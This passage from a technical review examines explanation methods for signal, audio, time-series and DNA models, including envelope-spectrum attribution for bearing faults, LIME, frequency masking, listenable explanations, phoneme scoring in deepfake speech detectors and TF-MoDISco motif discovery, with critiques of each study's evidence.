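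Each impact makes the surrounding machine parts ring briefly, often at several thousand hertz, so the vibration is a series of short bursts. In a frequency spectrum, their energy lies around the ringing frequency, and the fault frequency appears only as the spacing between neighbouring peaks. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) notes that this makes fault frequencies hard to read from the raw spectrum.

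### The envelope spectrum

Engineers instead look at the envelope, the outline that the fast oscillation fills. To compute it, they use the Hilbert transform $\mathcal{H}$, which shifts every wave in the signal by a quarter of a cycle. The envelope $e$ and phase $r$ at each moment are

$$e = \sqrt{x^2 + \mathcal{H}(x)^2}, \qquad r = \arg\big(x + i\,\mathcal{H}(x)\big), \qquad x = e \cos r.$$

If the signal is 3 at some moment and its Hilbert transform is 4, the envelope is 5 and $\cos r$ is 3/5. The envelope jumps at each impact and falls as the ringing fades, so its Fourier transform, the envelope spectrum, has peaks at the BPFO and its multiples. An engineer who finds these peaks concludes that the outer ring is damaged.

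Decker and colleagues use this spectrum as the readable part and the phase as the residual. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, the mapping is

$$z = \mathcal{F}(e), \qquad x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z) \cos(r).$$

Since $r$ is fixed, $\cos(r)$ is a list of constants. Rebuilding the signal is therefore one extra linear layer in front of the network, and any attribution method for neural networks applies to the combined model.

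### Three networks and a rule

The recordings come from a test rig at Paderborn University. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues describe the rig in detail in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*. They damaged some bearings by drilling, engraving or cutting a fine trench with electric sparks. They wore out others by running them under heavy load with thin oil, which produced more realistic damage such as small pits.

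Decker and colleagues took recordings of six healthy bearings, six with artificial outer-ring damage and five with real outer-ring damage, and cut them into quarter-second signals of 16,000 samples. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (FCN) and an LSTM, which reads a signal step by step, to tell healthy bearings from damaged ones. The 10,950 training signals were all recorded at 1,500 rpm, and the only damage in them was artificial. One test used 4,059 signals from bearings with real damage, along with healthy ones. Another used 3,070 signals at 900 rpm, of which 45% came from bearings with real damage.

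For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates an engineer. It reports a fault if the BPFO and its multiples hold more than a certain share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. The table shows precision (the percentage of reported faults that were real) and recall (the percentage of real faults that the model reported).

| Measure | Data | CNN | LSTM | FCN | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
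| Precision | Training data | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 94.9 |
| Precision | Real faults | 98.8 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 70.1 |
| Precision | 900 rpm | 99.4 | 99.6 | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| Recall | Training data | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 81.5 |
| Recall | Real faults | 95.6 | 81.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Recall | 900 rpm | 58.1 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 84.4 |

The networks performed almost equally well on the training data but differed widely on real faults, of which the FCN missed more than a third. At 900 rpm, the CNN and LSTM rarely raised a false alarm but missed over 40% of the faults, and the FCN did little better than guessing.

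The researchers chose the rule's threshold separately for each dataset using the correct answers, which gave the rule an advantage over the networks on new data. The networks' precision on real faults may also be too high, because they had probably trained on most of the healthy signals in that test. The rig's recordings contain about 5,760 healthy quarter-second signals at 1,500 rpm, and the training data used roughly 5,250 of them. Recall is unaffected, since it depends only on the damaged bearings.

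### Measuring agreement with engineers

Decker and colleagues tried to predict from the training data which network would cope best with real faults. They measured how much each network relied on the frequencies that an engineer would check. As *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out, an attribution map usually has no theoretical value to compare it against, so experts typically judge it by eye, but for bearings the BPFO provides such a value.

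Let $\phi_i$ be the score of frequency $i$ in the envelope spectrum, and let $I$ contain the BPFO and its first ten harmonics, with a margin of 2% because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula. The informative attribution share (IAS) is the part of the total attribution that falls on these frequencies:

$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

The informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR) compares the squared scores inside and outside $I$, in decibels:

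$$\mathrm{ISNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \phi_i^2}{\sum_{i \notin I} \phi_i^2}.$$

At 1,500 rpm, $I$ covers about 50 of the 8,000 frequencies in the envelope spectrum. Equal scores for all frequencies would therefore give an IAS of 0.6% and an ISNR of −22 decibels. A negative ISNR means the expert's frequencies have less than half the squared attribution, which can still be far more than chance.

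For each network, the researchers computed both measures on 200 training signals it classified as faulty, using integrated gradients, GradSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values), sampled Shapley values and LIME. They separated detectable faults, which the simple rule also found, from undetectable ones. On detectable faults, the CNN agreed most with the engineers' method, followed by the LSTM and the FCN, and performance on real faults followed the same order. In one recording of a real fault, the CNN relied mainly on the peak at the BPFO, while the FCN missed the fault and gave high scores to several unrelated peaks.

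Three networks are too few to show that agreement predicts performance. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure with no predictive value would produce the correct order one time in six. Using more signals or attribution methods does not help, because it does not add networks. The networks also differ in design, and a convolutional design could improve both agreement and performance without one causing the other. A stronger test would be to train many networks of each design and check whether agreement predicts performance within each design.

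All three networks also agreed more with engineers on detectable faults than on undetectable ones. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks use other characteristics when the classic symptoms are missing. But a model that ignores the timing of the impacts could show the same difference. Suppose it measures only loudness, $f(x) = \sum_n x_n^2$. Since $\cos^2 r$ averages about one half, the output is roughly half the energy of the envelope. Integrated gradients with silence as the baseline then score each envelope frequency in proportion to its energy, so the IAS is roughly the energy share that the rule uses to classify faults as detectable. The loudness model would therefore also score higher on detectable faults.

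At 900 rpm, agreement was low for all three networks, though higher for the CNN and LSTM than for the FCN. The low agreement may be partly due to the measure itself. The envelope spectrum of a quarter-second signal has a value only every 4 Hz, and the values nearest the BPFO of 45.8 Hz, at 44 and 48 Hz, are both more than 2% away from it. Unless the researchers padded the signals or widened the margin, the main fault frequency was missing from $I$ at this speed.

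The companion study covered five network designs and needed no residual. Decker and colleagues simulated vibrations with impacts at the fault frequency and others with impacts at random frequencies, and trained a linear classifier to separate each network's internal activations for the two groups. They then checked whether moving the activations towards the fault-frequency group raised the fault score. But the classifier separated the groups reliably in only two designs, so the method could not be trusted for the other three. The study therefore did not provide the larger comparison that the first study lacked.

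### When the edited signal no longer matches its description

The definition requires that splitting a signal and rebuilding it returns the same signal, but it allows an edited description to change when it is rebuilt into a signal and split again. The envelope and phase together have twice as many numbers as the signal, so most combinations of the two are not the envelope and phase of any signal.

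For example, suppose a machine produces a steady high tone whose loudness rises and falls 76 times per second, with envelope $e = 1 + \cos(2\pi \cdot 76\, t)$. To test the importance of the average level, an attribution method sets the envelope spectrum to zero at frequency zero. This leaves $\cos(2\pi \cdot 76\, t)$, which is negative half of the time. An envelope cannot be negative, so the rebuilt signal has the envelope $|\cos(2\pi \cdot 76\, t)|$. This edit was supposed to remove only the average, but the new envelope still averages 0.64, and the main peak of its spectrum has moved from 76 to 152 Hz.

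The phase can also carry information about the envelope. In a damaged bearing, each impact restarts the ringing, so the phase usually jumps at every impact. If a method removes the 76 Hz peak and its multiples from the envelope spectrum but keeps the phase, these jumps still occur 76 times per second. A network that detects the jumps could still recognise the fault, which would make the envelope frequencies seem less important than they are.

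Research on hearing has shown that a signal's phase can preserve much of its envelope. Ghitza flattened the envelope of a narrowband signal, kept its phase and passed the result through a filter for the same frequency range. The filter largely restored the original envelope, according to *On the Role of Theta-Driven Syllabic Parsing in Decoding Speech*. *Neuronal oscillations and speech perception* attributes the effect to a theorem from communications engineering, by which such a filter turns variations in phase into variations in loudness. The first layer of a convolutional network is also a set of filters, so it could recover part of an envelope that an attribution method has removed. How often this happens in bearing models is unknown.

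The severity of the problem depends on how the signal is split. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) list four ways to split vibration signals. The last column of the table shows whether a signal rebuilt from an edited description always has the strengths given in that description.

| Explanation space | Readable part | Residual | Edits preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
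| Frequency | strength of each wave | phase of each wave | yes |
| Envelope | strength of each wave in the envelope | phase of the signal, average of the envelope, phases of the envelope's waves | not always |
| Time-frequency | strength of each wave in each window | phases in each window | not always, if windows overlap |
| Cyclic-spectral | strength of each combination of pitch and repetition rate | phases in each window, phases of the combinations | not always |

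Their envelope split keeps the average in the residual, which prevents the error in the example above. Removing other frequencies can still make the envelope negative when the bursts are short. Researchers can check for such errors by computing the envelope of the rebuilt signal and comparing it with the edited envelope.

As with overlapping windows, integrated gradients with silence as the baseline are less affected by this problem, because their path contains only quieter copies of the recording. Shapley values and LIME remove many frequencies at once, so they are more likely to produce signals that don't match their descriptions.

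### The phase has no score of its own

A model may also use the phase directly. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a steady 3,000 Hz tone and 0 for a steady 2,000 Hz tone or for silence. If the tones are equally loud, they have the same constant envelope and therefore the same $z$. With silence as the baseline, integrated gradients assign the whole output for the higher tone to frequency zero of the envelope, and assign nothing for the lower tone. Completeness holds in both cases. But the network distinguishes the tones by pitch, which is stored entirely in the phase, so the explanation attributes to the envelope an effect that depends on the residual.

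*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a real bearing, whose outer-ring fault made the machine ring at both 2,870 and 3,400 Hz. The bursts at both frequencies repeated at the BPFO, about 108 Hz on that machine. Shapley values over the envelope spectrum showed that 108 Hz mattered, but not which of the two ringing frequencies the network used.

To separate them, the researchers applied a Fourier transform to short windows of the signal, squared the amplitudes, and applied a second Fourier transform to see how the energy at each pitch varied over time. Each feature in this cyclic-spectral space combines a pitch with a repetition rate. The scores showed that the bursts at 3,400 Hz contributed more. This method still holds the phases within the windows fixed. It also recovers the amplitudes by taking a square root, which fails if an edit makes the energy negative,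 so the software needs a rule for such cases.

Scoring the residual as well would show whether the model uses it. In the SHEP study, Chen and colleagues include the residual in the attribution as one to four extra features. Their envelope explanation therefore has 124 features, 120 of them readable, but their maps show only readable features. Publishing the residual's score beside the map would show how much of the prediction the readable features leave unexplained, although a single score for all the phases cannot show what information in them the model used.

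## Parts that can be masked, heard or named

Masks over parts leave almost everything in the residual because the readable description is only a list of switches, set to 1 for each part the program keeps and 0 for each part it removes. A part can be a word, a patch of a photograph or a frequency band, and only its switch receives a score.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used such switches in LIME, which explains one prediction of any model in five steps:

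1. Divide the input $x$ into parts, so that a list of ones stands for the original.
2. Draw random lists $z'$ by choosing how many parts to keep and then which ones.
3. Rebuild an input $z$ from each list, with a fill value in place of the removed parts, and run the model $f$ on it.
4. Give each rebuilt input a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x, z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original, so that similar inputs count more.
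5. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses only a few parts, by minimising

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2.$$

The linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and is interpreted in its place. Its coefficients are the scores of the parts. LIME needs only the original model's outputs, but it needs many of them, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes on a laptop.

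A linear surrogate cannot represent parts that affect the output only in combination. Suppose a siren detector outputs 1 if a recording contains both a rising and a falling tone, and 0 otherwise. If each tone is one part and all four combinations of present and absent tones have equal weight, the best linear fit is $g = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 z_1' + \tfrac12 z_2'$.

| Rising tone | Falling tone | Detector | Surrogate |
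|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both tones score ½. They would also score ½ if each tone alone raised the output by ½, so readers can't tell from the scores that the detector needs both. The surrogate's fit gives a hint, because the surrogate accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in the detector's output ($R^2 = 0.67$). If the tones worked separately, it would account for all of the variation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this fit along with the explanation.

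The switches also can't represent some properties that a model may use. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole photograph, so no choice of patches can explain the prediction. The average level of an ECG poses the same problem when each switch covers a stretch of time.

### How the division shapes the answer

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the choice of parts defines the question that the explanation answers. Many explanation programs nevertheless use a default division, such as splitting text at spaces or photographs along edges. The resulting parts may not be units that a person would recognise. Noise in an image can also change the patches, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant, according to *LIMEcraft* (2021).

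The number of parts matters even when the model and the recording stay the same. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if a recording contains a complete bird call. If the call lies in one part, that part scores 1. If the division cuts the call into several parts, the detector needs all of them, and a linear surrogate with equal weights gives these scores:

| Parts covering the call | Score of each part | Sum of the scores |
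|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

With ten parts, only one list in 1,024 keeps the whole call, so the detector's output is almost always 0 and the call appears unimportant. LIME reduces this effect by giving more weight to lists that keep most parts, but how much it helps depends on the width $\sigma$.

The fill value matters too. Text models can usually accept a sentence with a word missing, but an image model needs some colour in every pixel. Sokol and Flach hid all but one patch of a dog photograph. The model's confidence fell from 83% to 9% when they filled the hidden patches with black, but only to 77% when they filled each one with its average colour.

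### Random frequency masks

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, apply switches to the frequencies of a signal. Their program computes the Fourier transform, sets a random half of the frequencies to zero, transforms the result back and runs the model on it. It repeats this with thousands of masks. If $m_k^{(n)}$ is 1 when mask $n$ keeps frequency $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(n)}$ is the signal rebuilt with that mask, the score is

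$$R_k = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(\hat{x}^{(n)}\big) \, m_k^{(n)},$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ is the probability of keeping a frequency, here ½. The score is therefore approximately the model's average output over the masks that keep frequency $k$. The method needs no gradients, and it also works on the entries of a short-time Fourier transform.

An irrelevant frequency scores the average output over all masks, not zero. Suppose the siren recording also contains a hum that the detector ignores. Masks that keep the rising tone give an average output of ½, because half of them also keep the falling tone. Masks that keep the hum give ¼, the average over all masks. Subtracting ¼ from every score and doubling the result gives ½ for each tone and 0 for the hum, the same scores as the linear surrogate with equal weights.

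FreqRISE does not subtract the average, so its maps have a high background. On the artificial signals in which up to four frequencies define the label, the maps had an entropy of 7.09, close to the 7.16 that equal scores across all 1,281 frequencies would give. The highest scores were still on the right frequencies, so Brüsch and colleagues set the lowest 99.7% of scores to zero, which reduced the entropy to 1.17. This keeps about four frequencies, the maximum for this task, but for a real recording nobody knows in advance how many to keep.

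The number of masks and their resolution are also matters of judgement. The researchers used 10,000 masks for each AudioMNIST recording. They found that with fewer masks, the relevant frequencies still stood out but the irrelevant ones were harder to rule out. They drew each mask at 200 points, about 20 Hz apart, and interpolated between them. A finer grid would show more detail but probably need more masks.

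### Learned masks over frequency bands

Setting single frequencies to zero can create sounds that were not in the recording. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) show this in *FLEXtime* with a recording of a man saying "one". When they kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz, the rebuilt signal contained spurious oscillations, especially in the first 2,800 samples. A sharp cut in frequency spreads energy over time, which is the counterpart of spectral leakage. An ordinary bandpass filter, which fades out gradually at the edges of the band, did not produce these oscillations.

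FLEXtime therefore splits the signal with a bank of bandpass filters $h_1, \dots, h_L$ and gives each band a volume $m_l$ between 0 and 1:

$$x^M = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \, (h_l * x),$$

where $*$ means applying the filter. Instead of averaging over random masks, FLEXtime learns one mask for each recording by gradient descent. If $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the model originally gave to class $c$, and $\hat{y}_c^M$ is its probability for the masked signal, the program minimises

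$$-\hat{y}_c \log \hat{y}_c^M + \lambda \max\left( \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l - r, \; 0 \right).$$

The first term rewards masks that preserve the prediction. The second penalises masks whose average volume is above $r$, which the researchers usually set between 0.05 and 0.15.

FLEXtime measures something different from FreqRISE. Suppose a voice's fundamental frequency and its first harmonic are each sufficient for the prediction. FreqRISE's random masks give both the same high score, but FLEXtime's learned mask may keep only one, because adding the other would not improve the prediction much. A band missing from a FLEXtime map is therefore unnecessary given the bands that remain, but the model may still use it.

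For one recording of the digit six, FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies more clearly than the other methods did. When Brüsch and colleagues kept only those frequencies, the network still classified the recording as a six. This confirms that the frequencies were sufficient for the classification, but not that they were necessary.

The researchers also explained a network that identifies sleep stages from brain activity recorded at one pair of electrodes. They averaged the masks over all correctly classified recordings of each stage in one test set. For stage N2, the average had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, bursts of activity at 12 to 14 Hz that help to define this stage. The average for deep sleep had a peak near 2 Hz, as expected for slow waves. The average for wakefulness did not show the expected activity at 8 to 13 Hz. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that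 the electrodes recorded this activity poorly because they were towards the front of the head. This is plausible, but they did not test it with recordings from the back of the head.

A penalty on differences between neighbouring bands made the sleep maps easier to read. It also lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.746 to 0.724 when only the top 10% of frequencies remained. The filters are another source of error, because not every filter bank rebuilds the original signal exactly, even with all bands at full volume. Comparing the model's predictions on the rebuilt and original signals would show whether this error matters.

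*FREQuency ATTribution* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2025) also evaluates which frequencies matter, then either filters the signal or marks the relevant parts of the input.

### Masks over time and frequency

When the order of sounds matters, an explanation has to show which frequency occurs at which moment. In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) made artificial signals of this kind. One class has a low frequency at the start and a high one at the end, and another has the reverse. Separate lists of moments and frequencies would be the same for both classes, so only a map over time and frequency can distinguish them.

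Their method divides a signal into cells with a short-time Fourier transform and scores the cells in two ways. Insertion starts from an estimate of the signal's steady background and adds random groups of ten cells from the original. Deletion starts from the original and replaces random groups of ten cells with the background. In both cases the program draws 2,000 groups, averages the change in the class probability over the groups that contain a given cell, selects the most important cell and repeats the search among the rest. The combined score is

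$$\big| \, \alpha \cdot \text{insertion} - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{deletion} \, \big|.$$

The two averages usually have opposite signs for an important cell, because adding the cell raises the probability and removing the cell lowers the probability. The program uses all test signals of a class at once, so the result describes the class rather than a single prediction.

On the artificial signals, the combined method's eight top-ranked cells best matched the known answer, with an overlap score of 0.58 out of 1, against 0.55 for LIME. For the top cell alone, Kernel SHAP did better (0.42 against 0.33). On nine real datasets, removing the top cell lowered the class probability by 0.154 with the combined method and by 0.146 with LIME. This difference is much smaller than the variation between the three types of model that Chung and colleagues tested. They also used $\alpha = 0.2$, the best of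 three values on the same nine datasets, which slightly favours their method. The evidence therefore supports scoring cells of time and frequency more strongly than it supports this particular scoring method.

### Listening to the separated sources

Most people understand a sound better by hearing it than by looking at a picture of it, so *audioLIME* (Haunschmid et al., 2020) uses parts that people can listen to. A source-separation program splits a song into components such as vocals and drums. LIME then switches these on and off to score them, and the listener hears the highest-scoring components as the explanation.

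They give two examples from a network that labels music. For a song labelled "female vocalist", the top three components were all separated vocals with a female singer. For one labelled "rock", the top components contained drums and a distorted guitar. Both explanations make sense, but two chosen examples cannot show how often the explanations do. A follow-up, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), tests the method better, on a model that the researchers had deliberately confused, and the method could explain its abnormal behaviour.

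Sources have an advantage over patches of a photograph, because a song without drums is still a plausible song. But separation is imperfect. If a tenth of the singer's amplitude remains in another component, switching off the vocals leaves a faint voice that the model may still recognise, in which case the vocals score too low. Separation programs can also add artefacts, and they separate only certain types of source.

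A further limitation, noted in the follow-up, is that the method identifies which component mattered but not which aspect of it. If the vocals score highest, the network may have used the singer's pitch, the rhythm of the words or the echo on the voice. A listener who hears a woman singing is likely to assume that the network used the qualities that make her voice sound female.

### Decoders that produce an excerpt

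Another approach is to train a second network, a decoder, to extract the relevant sound. The decoder uses the classifier's internal activations to select what to keep from the recording, so it is not limited to the sources that a separation program can isolate.

Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, build their explanations from a fixed dictionary of spectral patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram as a sum of patterns whose volumes vary over time, supplies this dictionary. A trained interpreter estimates the volumes from the classifier's activations and then uses them to predict the classifier's output. Its training loss has three terms:

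$$\text{error in imitating the classifier} + \alpha \cdot \text{error in rebuilding the spectrogram} + \beta \cdot \text{total volume}.$$

The last term favours explanations with few active patterns. The program produces the excerpt by keeping the patterns that contributed most to the class and filtering the original recording accordingly. The interpreter is a surrogate, so these contributions apply to its own prediction, which may differ from the classifier's. Parekh and colleagues therefore also removed the selected patterns from recordings and measured how far the classifier's output fell.

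*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), by Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, has no separate prediction to imitate. Its decoder produces a mask $M$ over the spectrogram $X$, and the classifier $f$ itself judges the result during training. With $\hat{y}$ as the class that the classifier originally predicted and $\mathcal{L}$ as the usual classification loss, the decoder minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}} \, \mathcal{L}\big(f(M \odot X), \hat{y}\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}} \, \mathcal{L}\big(f((1 - M) \odot X), \hat{y}\big) + R(M).$$

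The first term rewards an excerpt that keeps the prediction, the second rewards a remainder that loses it, and $R(M)$ discourages masks that keep too much. The program combines the masked spectrogram with the original phases to make it audible. The researchers found the results more faithful than those of several gradient and masking methods, and listeners in a user study preferred them on average.

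However, listeners may like a clean, recognisable sound regardless of what the classifier used. Becker and colleagues addressed understanding more directly in a later version of their AudioMNIST study. They turned relevance scores into sound, and participants in their user study found these audible explanations easier to interpret than visual ones.

A trained decoder may also add structure. It learns from many recordings what each class usually sounds like, and it could extract that sound from a recording even when the classifier relied on something else. Suppose a classifier mistakes a burst of noise for a whistle because the noise is loud. Noise contains all frequencies, so the decoder could keep one narrow band, which sounds like a whistle. The excerpt would convince a listener that the classifier had detected a whistle-like tone, when it had actually responded to loudness.

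The usual reply is that anyone can feed the excerpt back to the classifier. If the prediction disappears, the excerpt has left out something the classifier needed. But the prediction could remain even if something is missing, since the classifier might accept the artificial whistle. Testing the rest of the recording helps to catch this. The noise without its narrow band is still loud, so the classifier would still predict a whistle, and the explanation would fail. The second term of the training loss penalises such failures only on average, so a user still has to run both tests on the recording in question.

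### Adding scores is not the same as scoring a group

Researchers can score small features and then pool the scores into named units, such as phonemes, instead of choosing readable parts first. Pooling can change the result.

Suppose $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output stays at 0 until the last input arrives. Each input comes last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, and the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to ⅔. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are grouped as one player, each of the two players comes last in half of the orders and receives ½. The pair's score falls from ⅔ to ½ and the score of $x_3$ rises from ⅓ to ½, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

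Other methods respond differently:

| Method | $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored separately, then added | $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored as one unit | Score of $x_3$ before and after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Random masks, average subtracted and doubled | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

For integrated gradients, the unit is a variable $u$ that scales both inputs together, so the function becomes $u^2 x_3$. The path from baseline to input doesn't change, so by the chain rule the pair's score equals the sum of the separate scores.

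Both Shapley results are correct. The first treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as independent contributors, and the second as one contributor that is either present or absent. Researchers who explain a model in terms of words or phonemes should therefore state whether they grouped the features before or after scoring them.

Averaging the scores within a unit can rank units differently from adding them up, because the total measures how much a unit contributed and the average measures how concentrated that contribution was. For example, if a vowel covers ten time frames with a score of 0.3 each and a consonant covers two frames with 0.9 each, the vowel has the larger total (3 against 1.8) but the consonant has the larger average.

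### Phonemes in fake speech

*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) explains a detector of computer-generated speech by scoring the phonemes in a recording. The researchers scored each moment of the recording with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by the gradients of the output. A speech recogniser transcribed the recording, a second program located each phoneme, and the researchers averaged the scores within each one.

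They applied this to a dataset with 16 ways of faking speech. The scores of many phonemes depended on how the fake was made. For the vowel in "go", the type of fake explained 13.5% of the variation in its score as evidence of fakery. Pauses received about 25% of the total score for genuineness with one type of fake but only 7% with another.

Averaging by phoneme can hide evidence that lies between phonemes. Taylor and colleagues found that the highest scores for genuine speech were typically 10 to 15 milliseconds from a boundary between two sounds. If the detector uses the transition from one sound to the next, the pooled scores split that evidence between the two phonemes and don't show that it came from the transition. The detector also uses features from WavLM, a speech model that combines information from across the recording, so a score at one moment may reflect sounds elsewhere. Taylor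 and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, and they leave removing phonemes to future work.

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the signal. Before doing so, they used integrated gradients to score the internal WavLM features of three detectors, and summed the scores at each moment. Three researchers then listened to 100 recordings and labelled the highest-scoring stretches with terms such as "silence", "breath" or "phoneme content". By these labels, AASIST relied mainly on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual phonemes, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

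To test the labels, the researchers altered the features in two ways. They replaced most of each silent frame with the average features of genuine silence, and they smoothed over the loudest phonemes. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. All values are percentages.

| Measure | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
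|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, original | 4.06 | 5.26 | 3.98 |
| Equal error rate, silence replaced | 5.08 | 5.32 | 4.54 |
| Fakes accepted at the original threshold, silence replaced | 99.99 | 5.50 | 47.01 |
| Equal error rate, loud phonemes smoothed | 17.81 | 5.17 | 4.03 |

With genuine silence, AASIST accepted almost every fake at its original threshold, so silence strongly affects its scores. But its equal error rate rose by only one percentage point. The change made nearly all recordings look more genuine, and with a new threshold AASIST could still separate most fakes from real speech, so it has evidence other than silence.

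The phoneme test did not confirm CA-MHFA's label as a detector that relies on phonemes. Smoothing the loud phonemes hardly affected it but greatly harmed AASIST. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA used other consonants instead and that AASIST was affected by the unnatural edit. Both explanations are possible, but removing sounds like "s" would be a more direct test, because the annotators had found CA-MHFA particularly sensitive to them and they may not be among the loudest.

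Readers can also take a name to mean more than the measurement behind it supports. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) name hidden neurons of a music classifier with combinations of tags such as "Soft" and "Melodic". They assign "Melodic" when a measure of the harmonic part of the sound is in the top quarter of the training data. They describe the tags as proxies, but a reader who sees only "Melodic" may think of a tune.

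### Trends and peaks

People often describe a curve by its rises, falls, peaks and troughs. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses these events to explain models that classify time series. It alters random segments of a series and finds the events in each altered version. It then groups similar events, such as peaks of about the same height at about the same time, and counts how many from each group appear in each version. A linear surrogate predicts the model's output from these counts. Finally, *L2GTX* merges similar groups from many series and reports, for each class, when the important events typically occur and how long or high they are.

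In a dataset of measured coffee spectra, the explanations for Arabica and Robusta beans highlighted the same region of the spectrum, so marking that region would not have distinguished them. The events distinguished them because high peaks mattered most for Robusta, while lower peaks and troughs mattered for Arabica.

The events cannot be switched on and off independently, however. The program alters a segment and then counts the events that remain, so removing a peak usually also removes the rise before it and the fall after it. If the three always disappear together, there is no way to tell from the data which one the model used. The surrogate uses ridge regression, which tends to spread weight across features that vary together, so all three may look important.

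Across six datasets and two types of network, the surrogates had an average $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.83. At 0.50, event counts explain half of the variation in the model's output. Mekonnen and colleagues concluded that merging groups preserves faithfulness, because $R^2$ stayed nearly constant as they merged more of them. But they calculated $R^2$ from the surrogates for single series, which the program fits before merging. Merging can affect this $R^2$ only by changing which series the program selects, so the merged explanation for a class remains untested. A direct test would use the merged events to predict the model's output on new series.

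## Sequence motifs

Biologists who study gene regulation usually want to know which proteins are involved. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. Humans have more than two thousand of them, each with its own characteristic motif, according to *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling*. A motif in an explanation therefore indicates a protein or a family of related proteins, unlike a score on a single DNA letter.

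A map of letter scores also describes only one sequence. Since a motif can occur anywhere and on either strand of the DNA, position 312 in one sequence doesn't correspond to position 312 in another, whereas 440 Hz is the same feature in every recording. Researchers therefore have to compare scores across many sequences to find motifs. The result is a list of patterns for the whole dataset, which can't be used to rebuild an input sequence.

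### Letter frequencies and contribution scores

The word motif can refer to two tables. The traditional one, a position frequency matrix, gives the share of sites that have each letter at each position. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the contribution weight matrix, which gives the average attribution score of each letter at each position, counting zero for sites that have a different letter there.

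The table below shows both for four made-up sites, with each letter's score beside it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | C 0 | G 0.8 | A 1.0 | T 0.9 | A 0.7 | A 0.4 |
| Site 2 | C 0 | G 0.6 | A 0.8 | T 0.7 | A 0.5 | A 0.4 |
| Site 3 | C 0 | G 0.8 | A 1.0 | T 0.9 | A 0.7 | C 0 |
| Site 4 | C 0 | G 0.6 | A 0.8 | T 0.7 | A 0.5 | T 0 |
| Frequency of the commonest letter | C 100% | G 100% | A 100% | T 100% | A 100% | A 50% |
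| Its average contribution | C 0 | G 0.7 | A 0.9 | T 0.8 | A 0.6 | A 0.2 |

The C before GATA is as frequent as the motif but contributes nothing to the prediction. It may be there only because the four sequences descend from a common ancestor. The contribution matrix therefore shows what the model used, if the attribution scores are correct, while the frequency matrix shows only what the sites have in common.

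### How TF-MoDISco builds a motif

TF-MoDISco is a widely used program for finding motifs in attribution scores. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe it in detail in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. Earlier methods displayed the network's individual filters, but several filters often respond to parts of the same motif, so the patterns overlap. Attribution scores instead combine the effects of all filters.

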